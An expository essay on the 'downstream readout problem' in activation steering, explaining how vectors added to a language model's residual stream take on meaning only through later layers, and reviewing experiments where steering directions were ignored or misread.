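# The downstream readout problem for concepts inserted into neural network activations

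## How a network's layers pass information on, and what inserting a vector means

The downstream readout problem arises when someone tries to insert a concept into a neural network from outside. Researchers can change what a large language model, the kind of network behind chat assistants, writes by adding a vector (a list of numbers) to its internal state while it runs. One vector makes the text more formal, and another changes it to German. But the vector has no meaning of its own. It acts as formality only if later parts of the network respond to it as they respond to formality in ordinary text, and nothing guarantees that they do. The insertion can also succeed only partly. In that case the model outputs the word for a concept, but no further computation uses the concept, so an answer that should depend on it doesn't change.

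### From tokens to the residual stream

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The model looks up a learned vector for each token, called its embedding. Every position in the text then has one vector, usually with thousands of entries, and each layer of the network revises these vectors in turn. After the last layer, the vector at the last position determines which token comes next.

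Nearly all current language models are transformers, and a lot of later work on steering borrows the description of them in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). Each layer has an attention part, made of several attention heads, followed by an MLP (multilayer perceptron), made of many small units. Each part computes something from the vector it receives and adds the result back to it, so at any depth the vector is the sum of the original embedding and everything the earlier layers have added. This running sum is called the residual stream. It does no processing itself, and whatever one layer adds stays there unless a later layer removes it. Elhage and colleagues saw hints of such removal in certain MLP units, whose output weights point almost opposite to their input weights and so would cancel what the units detect.

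Researchers say that a component "reads" from the stream and "writes" to it. Both are arithmetic operations, and the simplest example is an MLP unit, which has an input weight vector w and an output vector u. The unit reads by taking the dot product w·h with the stream vector h (multiplying matching entries, then adding the results). The dot product is large when h has a large component along w and zero when the two are perpendicular. The unit then applies a fixed nonlinear function to the dot product, for example one that turns negative values into zero, and writes by adding u, scaled by the result, to the stream. Many recent models use a variant with two input vectors per unit, which also reads by taking dot products.

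An attention head moves information between positions. It multiplies the stream vector at each position by a matrix W_V to get a much smaller vector, often with 64 or 128 entries. It then takes a weighted average of these small vectors over the current and earlier positions, multiplies the average by a second matrix W_O, and adds the result to the stream at the current position. The weights come from dot products between a "query" vector computed at the current position and a "key" vector computed at each position the head can draw on. An inserted vector can therefore change which positions the head draws on or what it copies from them. From here on, a "reader" is any later head, MLP unit or output matrix whose output depends on a given direction.

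Before each part of a layer reads the stream, a normalization step rescales the vector to a standard length. Elhage and colleagues leave this step out of their mathematics because, up to a variable scaling, it can be folded into the neighbouring weights. That scaling matters when inserting a vector, because it makes the effect depend on the inserted vector's length relative to the stream's. A vector of length 5 is a large change to a stream vector of length 10 but a negligible one to a stream vector of length 500. If the inserted vector is very long, normalizing the sum also shrinks everything else in the stream. This is partly why usable strengths differ widely between models. *Want Better Synthetic Data?* (2026) used strengths of 25 to 100 on Google's Gemma-2 models and 1 to 4 on Meta's Llama models, and attributed the difference partly to Gemma's larger residual-stream norms. A reported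 strength is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the model and the layer.

After the last layer, the model normalizes the stream once more and multiplies it by the output matrix, or unembedding, which has one weight vector for every token in the vocabulary. The dot product of the normalized stream with a token's weight vector is that token's score, or logit, and a softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. The output matrix reads the same running sum as the layers do, so a vector added anywhere in the stream can reach it directly. The vector can therefore lead the model to output a word even if no layer has used it.

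The logit lens relies on the same fact. An experimenter takes an activation from the middle of the network, skips the remaining layers, applies the final normalization and the output matrix, and looks at which words score highest. The same can be done with a vector on its own. Kialy, Shtarkberg and Klein (2026), in *A Universal Vibe?*, applied the lens to directions associated with slang in Gemma-2-9B-IT. Roughly half of the directions they tried favoured words like "dudes", "vibes" and "swag", while the rest gave lists with no evident pattern. Another direction distinguished slang from literal usage in Hebrew and Russian but not at all in English, yet it still favoured the English words "stuff", "crazy" and "gonna". The lens therefore shows a vector's direct effect on the word scores, which may be quite different from its effect after passing through the remaining layers.

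### Concepts as directions

All of this would be of little use for inserting concepts if concepts had no simple form inside the network. The usual assumption, the linear representation hypothesis, is that they often do: a concept corresponds to a direction, and the amount of the concept present corresponds to how far the activation extends along it. Masip, van de Ven and colleagues (2026), in *Putting a Face to Forgetting*, write a layer's activation on an input x as a weighted sum,

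a(x) = f₁(x)φ₁ + f₂(x)φ₂ + … ,

where each φ is the vector for one feature (yellowness, say) and each f says how strongly the input shows it. A later component can recover the amount of yellow with a readout vector r for which r·a(x) comes out close to f₁(x).

How close the readout comes to f₁ depends on the other features. If r equals φ₁ and has length one, the dot product is f₁ plus a contribution from every other active feature that isn't perpendicular to φ₁. Networks seem to represent more features than they have dimensions, which is called superposition, so some overlap is unavoidable and every readout is a bit noisy. High-dimensional space makes the noise more tolerable because the overlaps tend to be small. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) points out that in 2,048 dimensions a random direction is almost perpendicular to any given one, with a typical dot product between unit vectors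 of about 1/√2048, or 0.02. Random vectors of matched length are therefore a sensible control, because they disturb the network by the same amount but have almost no component along the direction under test.

Masip and colleagues call the hypothesis a working assumption, and it has exceptions. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, studied steering in Llama 2-7B-Chat on 36 datasets of assistant behaviours. Earlier work on these datasets had found that steering works well for some behaviours and badly for others. For each behaviour, Braun measured whether the activation differences between positive and negative examples pointed roughly the same way. Steering was more reliable when they did, and when the two groups of examples separated well along the steering direction. He concludes that steering becomes unreliable when a single direction poorly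 approximates whatever the model represents. The evidence is correlational, but it is a practical reason for caution, because a method for computing a vector always returns one, even when no single direction fits.

### Inserting a vector, and finding one to insert

The most common insertion is addition. At a chosen layer, and at one or more token positions, the experimenter changes the stream vector so that

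h becomes h + αv,

where v is the inserted vector, often scaled to length one, and α is a number that sets the strength. A negative α pushes the other way. For a reader with weights w, the dot product changes from w·h to w·h + α(w·v). Leaving normalization aside, the immediate effect on that reader depends entirely on the second term.

Instead of adding a vector, the experimenter can replace h with an activation recorded from another prompt, or replace only the part of h that lies along v. If v has length one, the partial replacement is h + (T − v·h)v, which sets the coordinate along v to a target T regardless of its previous value. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) compared addition with partial replacement in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using conflicting instructions such as requests for both JSON and plain text. The best results were nearly the same, at 0.530 for addition and 0.522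 for replacement, from a baseline of 0.132.

One can also insert a vector at the input in place of a token's embedding, where it passes through every layer like ordinary text. Soft prompts are trained sequences of such vectors.

*Unsupervised Concept Vector Extraction for Bias Control in LLMs* (2025) calls the difference of means the most widely used method for computing v. The experimenter collects prompts that show the concept and prompts that don't, averages each group's activations at one layer, and subtracts one average from the other. The two best-known recipes differ in how many prompts they use. According to *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026), Activation Addition subtracts one prompt's activations from another's, and Contrastive Activation Addition averages such differences over many pairs of prompts.

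Another source is a probe, a small linear model trained to predict some property from activations, whose weight vector is used as v. *How Much is Left?* (2026) trained a probe to predict how many tokens remain in an answer. Adding its weights at layer 24 of Llama-3.1-8B changed the average answer length from 227 tokens without insertion to 155 at α = −8 and 283 at α = +8. Kialy and colleagues took their slang directions from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into many candidate features, only a few of which are active at once. Each feature has its own vector, which can be inserted. Researchers can also start from an arbitrary v and adjust it by gradient descent until the model produces the desired output.

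Only gradient training uses the later layers to find the vector. The other methods, in their usual form, find a direction along which activations differ, without checking whether later layers respond to it. *How Language Models Choose Sides* gives a clear example of why this matters. At layer 12, the difference of means separated the two classes better than any other direction in the comparison, yet adding it raised the score only to 0.156 and caused refusals and repetition. Adding averaged probe weights, which separated the classes less well, raised the score to 0.530.

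### Formality, from extraction to output

A vector for formality, for example, can be built from a set of sentences in two registers. Rao and Tetreault (2018) supply such a set in *Dear Sir or Madam, May I introduce the GYAFC Dataset*, which pairs informal English sentences with formal rewrites by workers. On their scale, the average formality score rises from −1.06 to 0.12 with the rewriting, while average sentence length hardly changes, from 11.9 words to 12.6. Sentence length is worth checking in any such dataset because a difference of means picks up everything that differs between the groups on average, and a vector from badly matched sentences might well encode length.

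Scalena, Sarti and Nissim (2024), in *Multi-property Steering of Large Language Models with Dynamic Activation Composition*, built their English vector from this dataset, using the model Mistral 7B Instruct. They wrote pairs of prompts, each with the same four example questions followed by a new question. The examples had formal answers in one prompt and informal answers ("Sounds like a rhetorical question :)") in the other. They ran 30 such pairs through the model, recorded the output of every attention head at each step of the answer, averaged the outputs separately for the formal and informal prompts, and took the difference, Δ. Then they gave the model a question with no examples and added αΔ to the outputs of the same heads as it wrote its answer. This is equivalent to h + αv with a separate v for each layer, because a head's output passes through the matrix W_O before it joins the residual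 stream, so adding αΔ to the head adds αW_OΔ to the stream.

A formality classifier then scored the answers. The formal direction worked even at low strength, but this is weak evidence because the model writes formally by default. Reversing the direction gave stronger evidence, since at α = −1 the answers were less formal than the model's ordinary ones. Scalena and colleagues also found that even minimal steering, if continued past the first step, raised perplexity (a measure of how improbable a text is under the model) for both formal and informal output.

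Kialy and colleagues added the vector directly to the residual stream at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B-IT, using the average of ten sparse autoencoder features instead of a difference of means. When steered towards formality, the model continued "Yo, that party was" with "a lot of fun. I met some interesting people"; when steered towards informality, it continued with "LIT last night!" On a scale where 1 is highly formal, the average English score fell from 0.615 at α = −150 to 0.165 at α = +150, while random vectors of the same length kept it between 0.42 and 0.44 throughout. Another language model assigned the scores, and its ratings correlated only moderately with human ones (0.62), but it is hard to attribute such a large drop to scoring error when the random vectors had so little effect. Perplexity rose sharply past α = 100.

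The experiment does not examine the layers above layer 20, which lie between the addition and the completion. Some of their heads and units must have had weights with a sizeable dot product with v, and the output of those components must have led to casual wording. Kialy and colleagues leave identifying them to future work. The same formula can also fail. Kang, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering*, added difference-of-means vectors for various languages to four models, and at the latest layer they tested, the score was close to zero at every strength. Their score combines the right language with a relevant answer, so a zero may mean either no switch or unintelligible text. In both cases the vector was in the stream and the arithmetic was the same as at the layers where it worked. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) inserted its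 vector at layer 40 partly so that half the network would still be ahead of it. These results raise the question of what must be true of the later layers for an added vector to function as a concept.

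## Why an inserted direction means only what later layers make of it

The argument that later layers settle what an inserted vector means has four premises.

1. An inserted vector changes a model's output only through readers that respond to its direction.
2. In a frozen model, one whose weights nobody changes any more, every reader has fixed weights.
3. Training fitted those weights to the vectors that earlier layers wrote into the stream.
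4. A reader gives a settled response, one that amounts to the same concept from prompt to prompt, only to directions that training fitted it to read.

If training never shaped later layers to use a direction, that direction has no settled meaning. Inserting it might have no effect or a large one, but either result is an accident of weights learned for other purposes.

### Where the premises come from

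The first two premises come from the circuits literature, in which researchers try to work out the algorithms that a trained network's weights implement. Elhage and colleagues were describing ordinary computation rather than insertion, but two of their observations also apply to insertion. One is that the residual stream has no privileged basis. If an engineer rotated every vector in the stream, and rotated all the matrices that read from it or write to it to match, the model would behave identically. Suppose that inserting a vector v makes the original model write formally. Inserting v into the rotated model will probably do something else, because v is now at different angles to the weights. To make that model write formally, the engineer would have to insert the rotated v. Since the two models give the same outputs for every prompt, the entries of v alone can't determine which concept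 it represents.

The other observation is that units in distant layers are connected. If a unit in layer 3 has output vector u and a unit in layer 20 has input weights w, the first influences the second with strength w·u (ignoring normalization), despite the sixteen layers between them. Elhage and colleagues call these products virtual weights. An experimenter who inserts v in effect adds another unit to the network, with a virtual weight w·v to every later unit. Training did not shape these new weights as it did the model's own.

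For the third premise there is a derivation, though only in a toy model. Masip and colleagues analyse a linear network in which a single reader w draws on a sum of feature vectors φ₁, φ₂ and so on. One step of gradient descent changes them by

Δφᵢ = −η cᵢ w and Δw = −η (c₁φ₁ + c₂φ₂ + …),

where η is the step size and cᵢ is an error term that appears in both formulas. When feature i contributes too little to the output, cᵢ is negative, and the feature and the reader move toward each other. The second formula also has a consequence for insertion. The reader only ever moves along feature vectors, so its component along a direction that no feature uses keeps its random starting value, or shrinks if the training includes weight decay. A vector inserted along that direction would get a response left over from initialization. In real language models, superposition probably makes the features cover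 every direction a little, and the likelier outcome there is a jumble of weak accidental responses. But the reading does seem to be specific. *Talking Heads* (2024) found, in two language models, that earlier components write certain features into subspaces of very few dimensions, from which later layers read them out.

A network can write a concept along one direction and read it along another. Doumanoglou, Driessens and Zarpalas (2025) analyze this for vision networks in *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence*. Let an activation be αs + βd, where s carries the concept and d is unrelated variation. A reader that recovers α needs w·s = 1 and w·d = 0. With s = (1,0) and d = (1,1), the only solution is w = (1,−1), which points 45 degrees away from s. Probe training looks for something like w. A good w can be used to detect where the concept is present, but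 not to tell whether the network's later layers respond to it. Doumanoglou and colleagues therefore recommend intervening along s. That recommendation doesn't hold in every case, since averaged probe weights worked better than the difference of means in the conflicting-instructions experiment described earlier.

The fourth premise matters because an insertion gives later layers inputs they didn't get in training. In *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) prove that, almost surely, no prompt produces exactly the same activation as steering does. Prompts are strings of tokens from a finite vocabulary, so they produce only a countable set of points in activation space, and shifting one of these points by a steering vector has probability zero of landing exactly on another. The theorem doesn't rule out a steered activation lying close to one that a prompt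 produces, so the paper's experiments are more informative. Mishra and colleagues searched for prompts that would reproduce steered activations in three language models and found none that came close.

### A stream with two readers

A three-dimensional stream illustrates most of the possible failures. Suppose it has two readers, r₁ = (1,0,0) and r₂ = (0,1,1), and that training fitted r₂ to a feature that earlier layers write as (0,1,1).

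The vector v = (0,1,−1) has a dot product of 0 with r₁ and 1 − 1 = 0 with r₂, so inserting it changes neither reading and has no effect on later layers. Inserting (0,1,0) to represent a new concept raises the second reading by 1, half of what the old feature (0,1,1) would add. Because r₂ gives the same output for the new vector as for the old feature at half strength, later layers process the new vector as the old feature. Adding any multiple of v to (0,1,1) leaves the second reading at 2, so a whole line of vectors has the same effect as the old feature.

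A vector that no component reads can still weaken other readings through normalization. Adding 6v to h = (3,0,0) gives (3,6,−6). The first reading is still 3 and the second is still 0, but the length of the stream vector has grown from 3 to √(9 + 36 + 36) = 9. If the next layer divides the vector by its length, the reading along r₁ falls from 3/3 = 1 to 3/9 = 1/3. At the output, this kind of shrinkage makes a model's predictions less confident. Scores of 3 and 0 for two words correspond to probabilities of about 95% and 5%, and dividing both scores by three changes these to about 73% and 27%.

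Trained models already contain this mechanism. In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) examined the output matrix of GPT-2 Small, which turns a 768-dimensional stream into 50,257 word scores. Roughly the last dozen of its directions have almost no effect on any score. A few units in the final layer, called "entropy neurons", have large output weights that point almost entirely into those directions. They lengthen the stream vector, so the final normalization scales everything down, and the probabilities even out while the ranking of words barely changes. Stolfo and colleagues confirmed this by fixing each neuron at its average value, with and without the normalization scale held constant. Holding the scale constant removed much of the effect on the loss for entropy neurons but made little difference for randomly chosen ones. *Universal Neurons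 in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) had earlier reported that directly increasing such a neuron's activation sharply increased the scale. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) reports similar changes in confidence from removing certain sparse autoencoder features in the output matrix's weakest directions. If inserting a long vector produces hesitant or scattered text, the cause may therefore be the vector's length alone.

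### The later layers as a function

For a real network, write F for everything that happens after the insertion, from the stream vector h to the scores for the next word. The steered output is F(h + αv). For small α,

F(h + αv) ≈ F(h) + αJv,

where J, the Jacobian of F at h, is a table of slopes with one row for each word in the vocabulary and one column for each dimension of the stream. Multiplying J by v gives the rate at which every word's score changes as the insertion gets stronger. The vectors with Jv = 0 make up the null space of J, and to a first approximation the output doesn't respond to them at all. If the two readings in the example were the output, and the network had no normalization, J would have the rows r₁ and r₂, and its null space would be the line through (0,1,−1).

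Unlike that small table, a real J changes with h, so a direction can be in the null space for one prompt and outside it for another. *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation* (2026) likewise states that a fixed vector's effect depends on the hidden state and on the computation that follows. The approximation also becomes less accurate as α grows, because a unit that is switched off has a slope of zero until a strong enough push switches it on. And the formula covers only the next word, whereas attention heads may use v many tokens later.

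### Can behaviour identify a steering vector?

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, turn the null space into a proof that nobody can recover "the" direction for a concept from a model's behaviour. Take a steering vector v and any nonzero v₀ with Jv₀ = 0. Then

J(v + v₀) = Jv + Jv₀ = Jv,

so v and v + v₀ have the same first-order effect. Any multiple of v₀ would do as well, which gives infinitely many vectors that behave alike and point in different directions.

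The algebra is right, but the argument needs a nonzero v₀ in the null space of J. J has far more rows (tens of thousands of words) than columns (a few thousand dimensions), so its null space could contain only zero. Venkatesh and Kurapath reply that the effective rank of J is low in practice. But low effective rank means that many directions have a small effect rather than none, and a large enough multiple of such a direction would have a noticeable effect. Venkatesh and Kurapath also assume that the same v₀ works for every prompt, which requires it to lie in the null space of every J, since J changes from prompt to prompt.

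Venkatesh and Kurapath's estimate of the null space's size doesn't use J. They recorded activations on 200 prompts, counted the directions along which the activations varied appreciably (57 to 63 out of 4,096 in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct), and treated the rest as inert. With one activation per prompt, 200 prompts can't reveal more than 200 directions, whatever the network does. A more serious problem is that later layers may still read directions along which activations vary little. Guda (2026), in *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams*, separated the few directions along which prompts differ most from the remaining thousands, and scrambled each set at an early layer while preserving its length. Over ten models, scrambling the low-variance remainder shifted the next-word distribution by 2.8 nats on average (by KL divergence, a measure of how far two distributions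 differ), while interventions on the high-variance directions shifted it by between 0.005 and 0.052. The remainder is much bigger and also contains whatever all the prompts have in common, so this doesn't show that each low-variance direction matters, but it does rule out treating the whole region as unread. Venkatesh and Kurapath acknowledge that they haven't verified that their estimated null space matches that of J.

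In the behavioural tests, researchers computed a difference of means v for each of five traits, including formality and sentiment, in two models. They then added a random unit vector perpendicular to v and had classifiers score the text generated with and without this change. With ten random vectors per trait, the scores differed by 0.12 to 0.13 standard deviations on average, below the usual threshold of 0.2 for a negligible effect. But a vector of length one may be too short to matter. In GPT-2 Small, according to *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (2024), two real activations at layer 6 lie about 82 apart on average. Lengths differ between models, so that figure doesn't transfer directly to Llama or Qwen, but it suggests how small a change of length one can be. Even so, when the researchers tried 50 random directions, the difference for sentiment was above 0.2 in both models.

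An appendix to the same paper has the better experiment, which uses a perpendicular vector as long as v. In Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, adding v for formality moved the word scores by 43.7, and adding the perpendicular vector on top moved them by another 40.9. Across the five traits, the second movement was 85% to 105% as large as the first. A vector in the null space would not have moved the scores. Venkatesh and Kurapath instead emphasize that the effect of v + v⊥ is closer to that of v than the effect of an unrelated random vector as long as v is, with the ratio of the two distances between 0.67 and 0.73 in Qwen. Geometry alone predicts a ratio of about 0.71, because v + v⊥ lies one length of v away from v, while a random vector lies about √2 lengths away. In Llama the ratios are lower, from 0.47 to 0.68, and the perpendicular vector moves the scores less than v does, which suggests that later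 layers respond more to v than to an arbitrary direction.

They also compared v with a second vector, the main axis along which the same activations vary. The most striking pair was for sentiment in Llama, where the two vectors had a cosine of −0.54, so they pointed more against each other than together, yet the resulting texts differed by only 0.19 standard deviations. That figure compares the two steered texts with each other, not with unsteered text. Two vectors that both do very little would also produce similar texts, so the result doesn't show that nearly opposite directions can mean the same thing. A principal axis normally has an arbitrary sign and unit length, so the second vector may have done almost nothing unless they lengthened it.

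I would keep the modest form of their conclusion.

Different vectors can have effects that no behavioural test could distinguish, so steering successfully with v doesn't show that v is the model's own direction for a concept. But an inserted vector doesn't have to match that direction exactly, as long as later layers respond to both in the same way.

### Ignored, misread, said and used

The two-reader example covers all four possible outcomes of an insertion if r₁ holds the output weights for the concept's word and r₂ is a unit that a further step of reasoning depends on.

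| Grade | What happens to the inserted vector | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ignored | Its effect is no larger than that of a random vector of the same length | (0,1,−1) |
| Misread | Later layers respond to it, but as something other than the intended concept | (0,1,0), intended as a new concept |
| Said | It only raises the probability of the concept's word | (1,0,0) |
| Used | Further computation takes it as input | (0,1,1), intended as the feature that r₂ reads |

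The first grade needs a comparison with random vectors because an effect is almost never exactly zero. Elhage and colleagues calculate that halfway through a 50-layer transformer, the MLP units in later layers outnumber the residual stream's dimensions by about 100 to 1, so no vector can be perpendicular to all of their weights. Under this comparison, an ignored vector isn't necessarily harmless, since a long random vector also disturbs the model.

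Whether an inserted direction counts as misread depends on what the experimenter wanted. Someone who wanted the feature that r₂ reads could insert (0,1,0) at double strength and have no reason to call the result a misreading, unless they later found a third reader that responded to the second coordinate alone. It is harder to tell from outside whether the model is using a concept or only producing its word, because the right word may appear in both cases. The two can be distinguished only with a question whose answer depends on the concept but isn't the concept's own word.

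### Three objections

Large vectors always have some effect, whether or not anything was trained to read them. This weakens the first premise. In the normalization example, 6v changed r₁'s reading even though r₁ didn't respond to its direction. But that effect depends on length, and any other unread vector of the same length, perpendicular to h, would have had the same effect. It therefore can't make one direction mean formality and another mean German.

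Direction still matters when length is held fixed. In *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) rotated early activations toward various directions without changing their length, and measured how far the residual stream had moved near the end of the network. Small rotations did almost nothing, whatever the direction. Larger ones had an effect even for random directions, but in Gemma-2-9B the effect was stronger along difference-of-means directions for wealth and gender. The model was also more sensitive to these directions than to blends of them. If only the overall size of a change mattered, each direction in an even blend would need about 71% of the push it needs alone to reach a given effect. The fitted exponent implies about 75%. The difference is small, but a similar pattern appeared in six models and not for random directions.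 This fits the idea that later layers respond more strongly to particular directions, although Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim caution that the test alone can't establish that a direction is a feature.

Later layers can undo even large changes. Guda rotated the few highest-variance directions by about 100 degrees at an early layer in seven dense models, and the later layers rotated them back to within two degrees of their original orientation before the output.

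Another objection concerns the direct route to the output matrix described earlier. A vector for the word "violin" added at layer 5 can raise that word's score even if no component at layer 6 has received such a vector before. This weakens the third premise, because a reader can respond predictably to a vector that no earlier layer wrote at that depth. But the direct route can only make the model more likely to say the word, and any other use of the concept requires the layers that the route bypasses. Elhage and colleagues consider a transformer with no layers at all, in which the token's embedding goes straight to the output matrix. Such a model can learn that "Obama" often follows "Barack", but it cannot combine one token with another.

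The last objection is that untrained layers also respond to new inputs, since soft prompts can steer networks with random weights. This weakens the fourth premise. Training does change the kind of response. *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (2024) found that trained models divide activation space into regions within which small changes barely affect the output, with different regions for dissimilar prompts, and that randomly initialized models have no such regions. But random weights are still fixed, so an optimizer with access to the output can search for a vector that produces the desired response. The vector is then fitted to the later layers instead of the reverse. The argument still applies fully to vectors that an experimenter chose without using the later layers, including differences of means, probe weights and sparse autoencoder features.

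## When inserted directions are ignored or misread

Several papers from 2026 report that researchers found a variable in a network's activations, added the matching direction, and saw no useful change in behaviour. One possible reason is that the later layers don't use the variable. Another is that they do, but the experimenter added the wrong vector, or the right one in the wrong place or at the wrong length. These failures look much the same, so telling them apart depends a lot on how each experiment was set up.

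### A probe direction with almost no effect

The largest negative result comes from *Lagged Coupling* (Xun, 2026), which studied Pythia, a family of open models released with weights saved throughout training. Xun tested six model sizes, from 160 million to 12 billion parameters, each at eight points between step 1,000 and the final step, 143,000. On four families of simple answer-format tasks, a probe could read the target variable from the residual stream almost perfectly in all 48 resulting networks. Its AUROC, the chance that it scores a random positive example above a random negative one, was at least 0.990 even at step 1,000.

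Xun then scaled the probe's weight vector to length one, added it to the stream, and measured how much the right answer's score changed relative to that of the highest-scoring wrong answer. In 43 of the 48 networks, the effect was within two standard deviations of what random vectors of the same length produced. Four of the five exceptions moved the answer in the wrong direction, all within the first 2,000 steps. Chance would produce about two exceptions in 48 comparisons, so five is weak evidence of an effect.

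It is hard to tell whether a vector of length one was strong enough. At the end of training, the 12B model's typical component along the probe direction was 2.16, so adding 1 was a sizeable change. At step 1,000 the component was only 0.038, so the addition was about 26 times as large. But the effect on later layers also depends on the length of the whole stream vector, which the paper does not report. The results for random vectors suggest that the edits were small. In the 12B model, random vectors typically moved the score by 0.033. The largest effect of a probe direction anywhere in the study was 0.016, which would shift an even choice between two words to about 50.4% against 49.6%. The experiment therefore compares probe directions with random vectors when both had negligible effects.

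Xun replies that the effect stays flat as the strength increases, and that the random vectors had the same length as the real one. The second point doesn't help, because matching lengths only tests whether the direction beats a random one at that length. A real difference between directions may appear only at larger sizes, as with Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim's rotations. A flat curve over a wide range of strengths would be good evidence that later layers ignore the direction, but Xun reports neither the curves nor the strengths, so readers can't check that the effect is flat.

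The paper also claims that later layers increasingly ignore the direction as training goes on. Its evidence is that the effect of a unit push, divided by the typical component along the direction, ends up at about 0.1% in the three largest models. But this ratio can fall even when later layers use the direction more. To a first approximation, the component's total contribution to the answer is its size times the effect of a unit push. If that effect stays constant while the component grows 57-fold, as the component did in the 12B model, the contribution grows too, even though the ratio shrinks.

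The networks' own answers limit what the null result can mean. At step 1,000, the 2.8B model's answer scores separated the two classes with an AUROC of 0.534, barely better than guessing, so the network may well have had no reader for the variable yet. By the end of training, the AUROC was 0.968, so something in the network was carrying the variable to the output, but the probe direction still had no detectable effect. This shows at most that the relevant readers didn't respond to this vector at this layer and length.

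### Variables the model does not act on

A variable that a probe can decode but that the model doesn't act on, even in ordinary use, is a better candidate for a missing reader. Liang, Cheng and Wajid (2026), in *Decodable but Not Actionable*, looked for such variables using engineering sketches written as text, with lines and circles given by their coordinates. Probes on eight models could tell which of eight relations held between two elements (parallel, tangent, no constraint and so on) with macro-F1 scores of 0.68 to 0.73, where guessing gives about 0.125 and 1 is perfect. When the models had to name the relation themselves, they scored 0.03 to 0.34.

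The probe partly picks up information carried over from the input. Probes on untrained networks of the same design, with random weights, still scored 0.48 to 0.55. On a second task, judging whether a whole sketch had too few constraints, the right number or too many, probes scored 0.68 to 0.69 on random networks and only 0.72 to 0.74 on trained ones. A high probe score is therefore weak evidence that the network learned to use the variable. Xun's earliest networks had already trained for at least 1,000 steps, so his experiment can't rule out the same explanation for his near-perfect probe scores.

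Liang and colleagues then tried steering in three of the models. They took pairs with no constraint between them and added the difference of means between "no constraint" and "parallel", at lengths from 0.5 to 8. At length 8, the answer became "parallel" in 0 to 7.0% of cases, compared with 0.5 to 8.2% for random directions, so by this measure the vector was no more effective than a random direction.

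But these models almost never answer "parallel" even when the lines are parallel. Qwen2.5-3B did so for none of the 250 truly parallel pairs, OLMo-3-7B for 6.8% and Llama-3.1-8B for 7.2%. The connection between the relation and its word was missing or nearly missing before anything was inserted, so even a vector that perfectly reproduced the real activation could hardly have done better. Fine-tuning on 400 labelled pairs raised the three models' scores to between 0.64 and 0.70, but Liang and colleagues point out that fine-tuning can change the representation as well as whatever reads it.

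The same doubt applies to *Representation Without Control* (Walsh and Barkett, 2026). The paper studies the realization effect, a finding in behavioural economics that people tend to take more risk after a loss on paper and less after one they have settled. Walsh and Barkett used 756 pairs of scenarios, each with one open and one settled outcome, to compute a difference-of-means direction at layer 18 of Gemma 3 4B. On new pairs of the same kind, the settled version lay further along this direction 91% of the time. They then added the direction to the model's activations on 648 prompts that asked for a wager of up to 1,000 Swiss francs, at strengths from −50 to +150. The average wager rose by 7 to 15 francs at every strength, including the negative one, and the median change was zero.

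A rise that occurs with either sign of the vector looks like the result of general disturbance, but Walsh and Barkett don't report the comparison with random directions that would confirm this. The vector's strength is probably not the problem. On the wager prompts, the two versions of a scenario differed by an average of 137 along the direction, so +150 was about the size of the natural difference, assuming both numbers refer to the same unit-length vector. The problem may well be position, because they added the vector only at the final token, while a real prompt can carry the difference at many earlier positions that later attention heads can also use.

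There is also some evidence that the model made little use of the distinction in the first place. When asked directly whether an outcome was realized or on paper, the unsteered model was right 52% of the time. Some of those prompts repeated their instructions by mistake, so the figure is only a rough check. Within matched pairs, differences along the direction were nearly uncorrelated with differences in the wager (correlation 0.07).

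### Responses to something else

In other cases, later layers respond to an inserted direction but misread it. Liang and colleagues also counted how often steering changed the answer, whether or not it changed to the intended label. At layer 4 and the greatest vector length, the "parallel" vector changed 87.5% of Llama's answers, compared with 32.1% for random directions. On the task about whole sketches, the vector for "the right number of constraints" changed 99.5% of OLMo's answers, none of them to the intended label, compared with 50.7% for random directions. In Qwen, the "parallel" vector changed only 5% of answers. The researchers used the same vector lengths in all three models without adjusting for the length of each model's activations, so the push may have been weaker in Qwen.

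Liu (2026) gives a more thorough example in *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*. Llama-3.1-8B answered medical exam questions ten times each, and Liu classed a wrong answer as overthinking if the model got the same question right in at least six of the ten attempts. A probe on the last token of a finished answer could distinguish these wrong answers from others. Liu tried 29 ways of using such directions to correct errors on 1,273 test questions, including differences of means, probe weights, several layers at once and subspaces of up to five dimensions. None reliably helped, and the main version changed accuracy by −0.2 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −2.8 to +2.4.

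The vectors were strong enough to change answers. At a typical setting, the push was about 17% of the stream's length, and in the three conditions for which Liu examined the full text, 38% to 56% of the answers changed, and answers shifted towards one option. The code also worked, since the same procedure changed refusals when Liu used a refusal direction. The model was using the overthinking direction, because removing it from the stream lowered accuracy by 3.6 points, while removing random directions made almost no difference. Liu's explanation is entanglement. About 88% of each error vector lay along a direction common to all the kinds of error he studied, and pushing along that direction lowered accuracy by 12.1 points.

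The weakest part of the study is the probe. It was right 71.6% of the time, but always guessing "not overthinking" would have been right 66.7% of the time, and it caught only 34% of the overthinking cases. A probe applied before the model started its answer did little better than chance (54.4% against 50%), so most of the signal comes from text the model hasn't yet written when steering begins. It also isn't obvious why one fixed direction should correct answers, since that means moving to option B on one question and option D on the next. The experiment is good evidence that later layers misread these vectors, but weaker evidence that they failed to read a well-defined concept.

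*GAN Dissection* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2018) studied a network that generates pictures of churches and found a small group of units that produce doors. Turning these units up at one spot in an intermediate layer made a door appear if the spot was on a building, and the door's size and colour suited the wall. The same change in the sky or on a tree produced no door. The later layers combine the inserted signal with what surrounds it and can cancel it. A success rate averaged over all positions would therefore understate the effect on buildings and overstate it in the sky.

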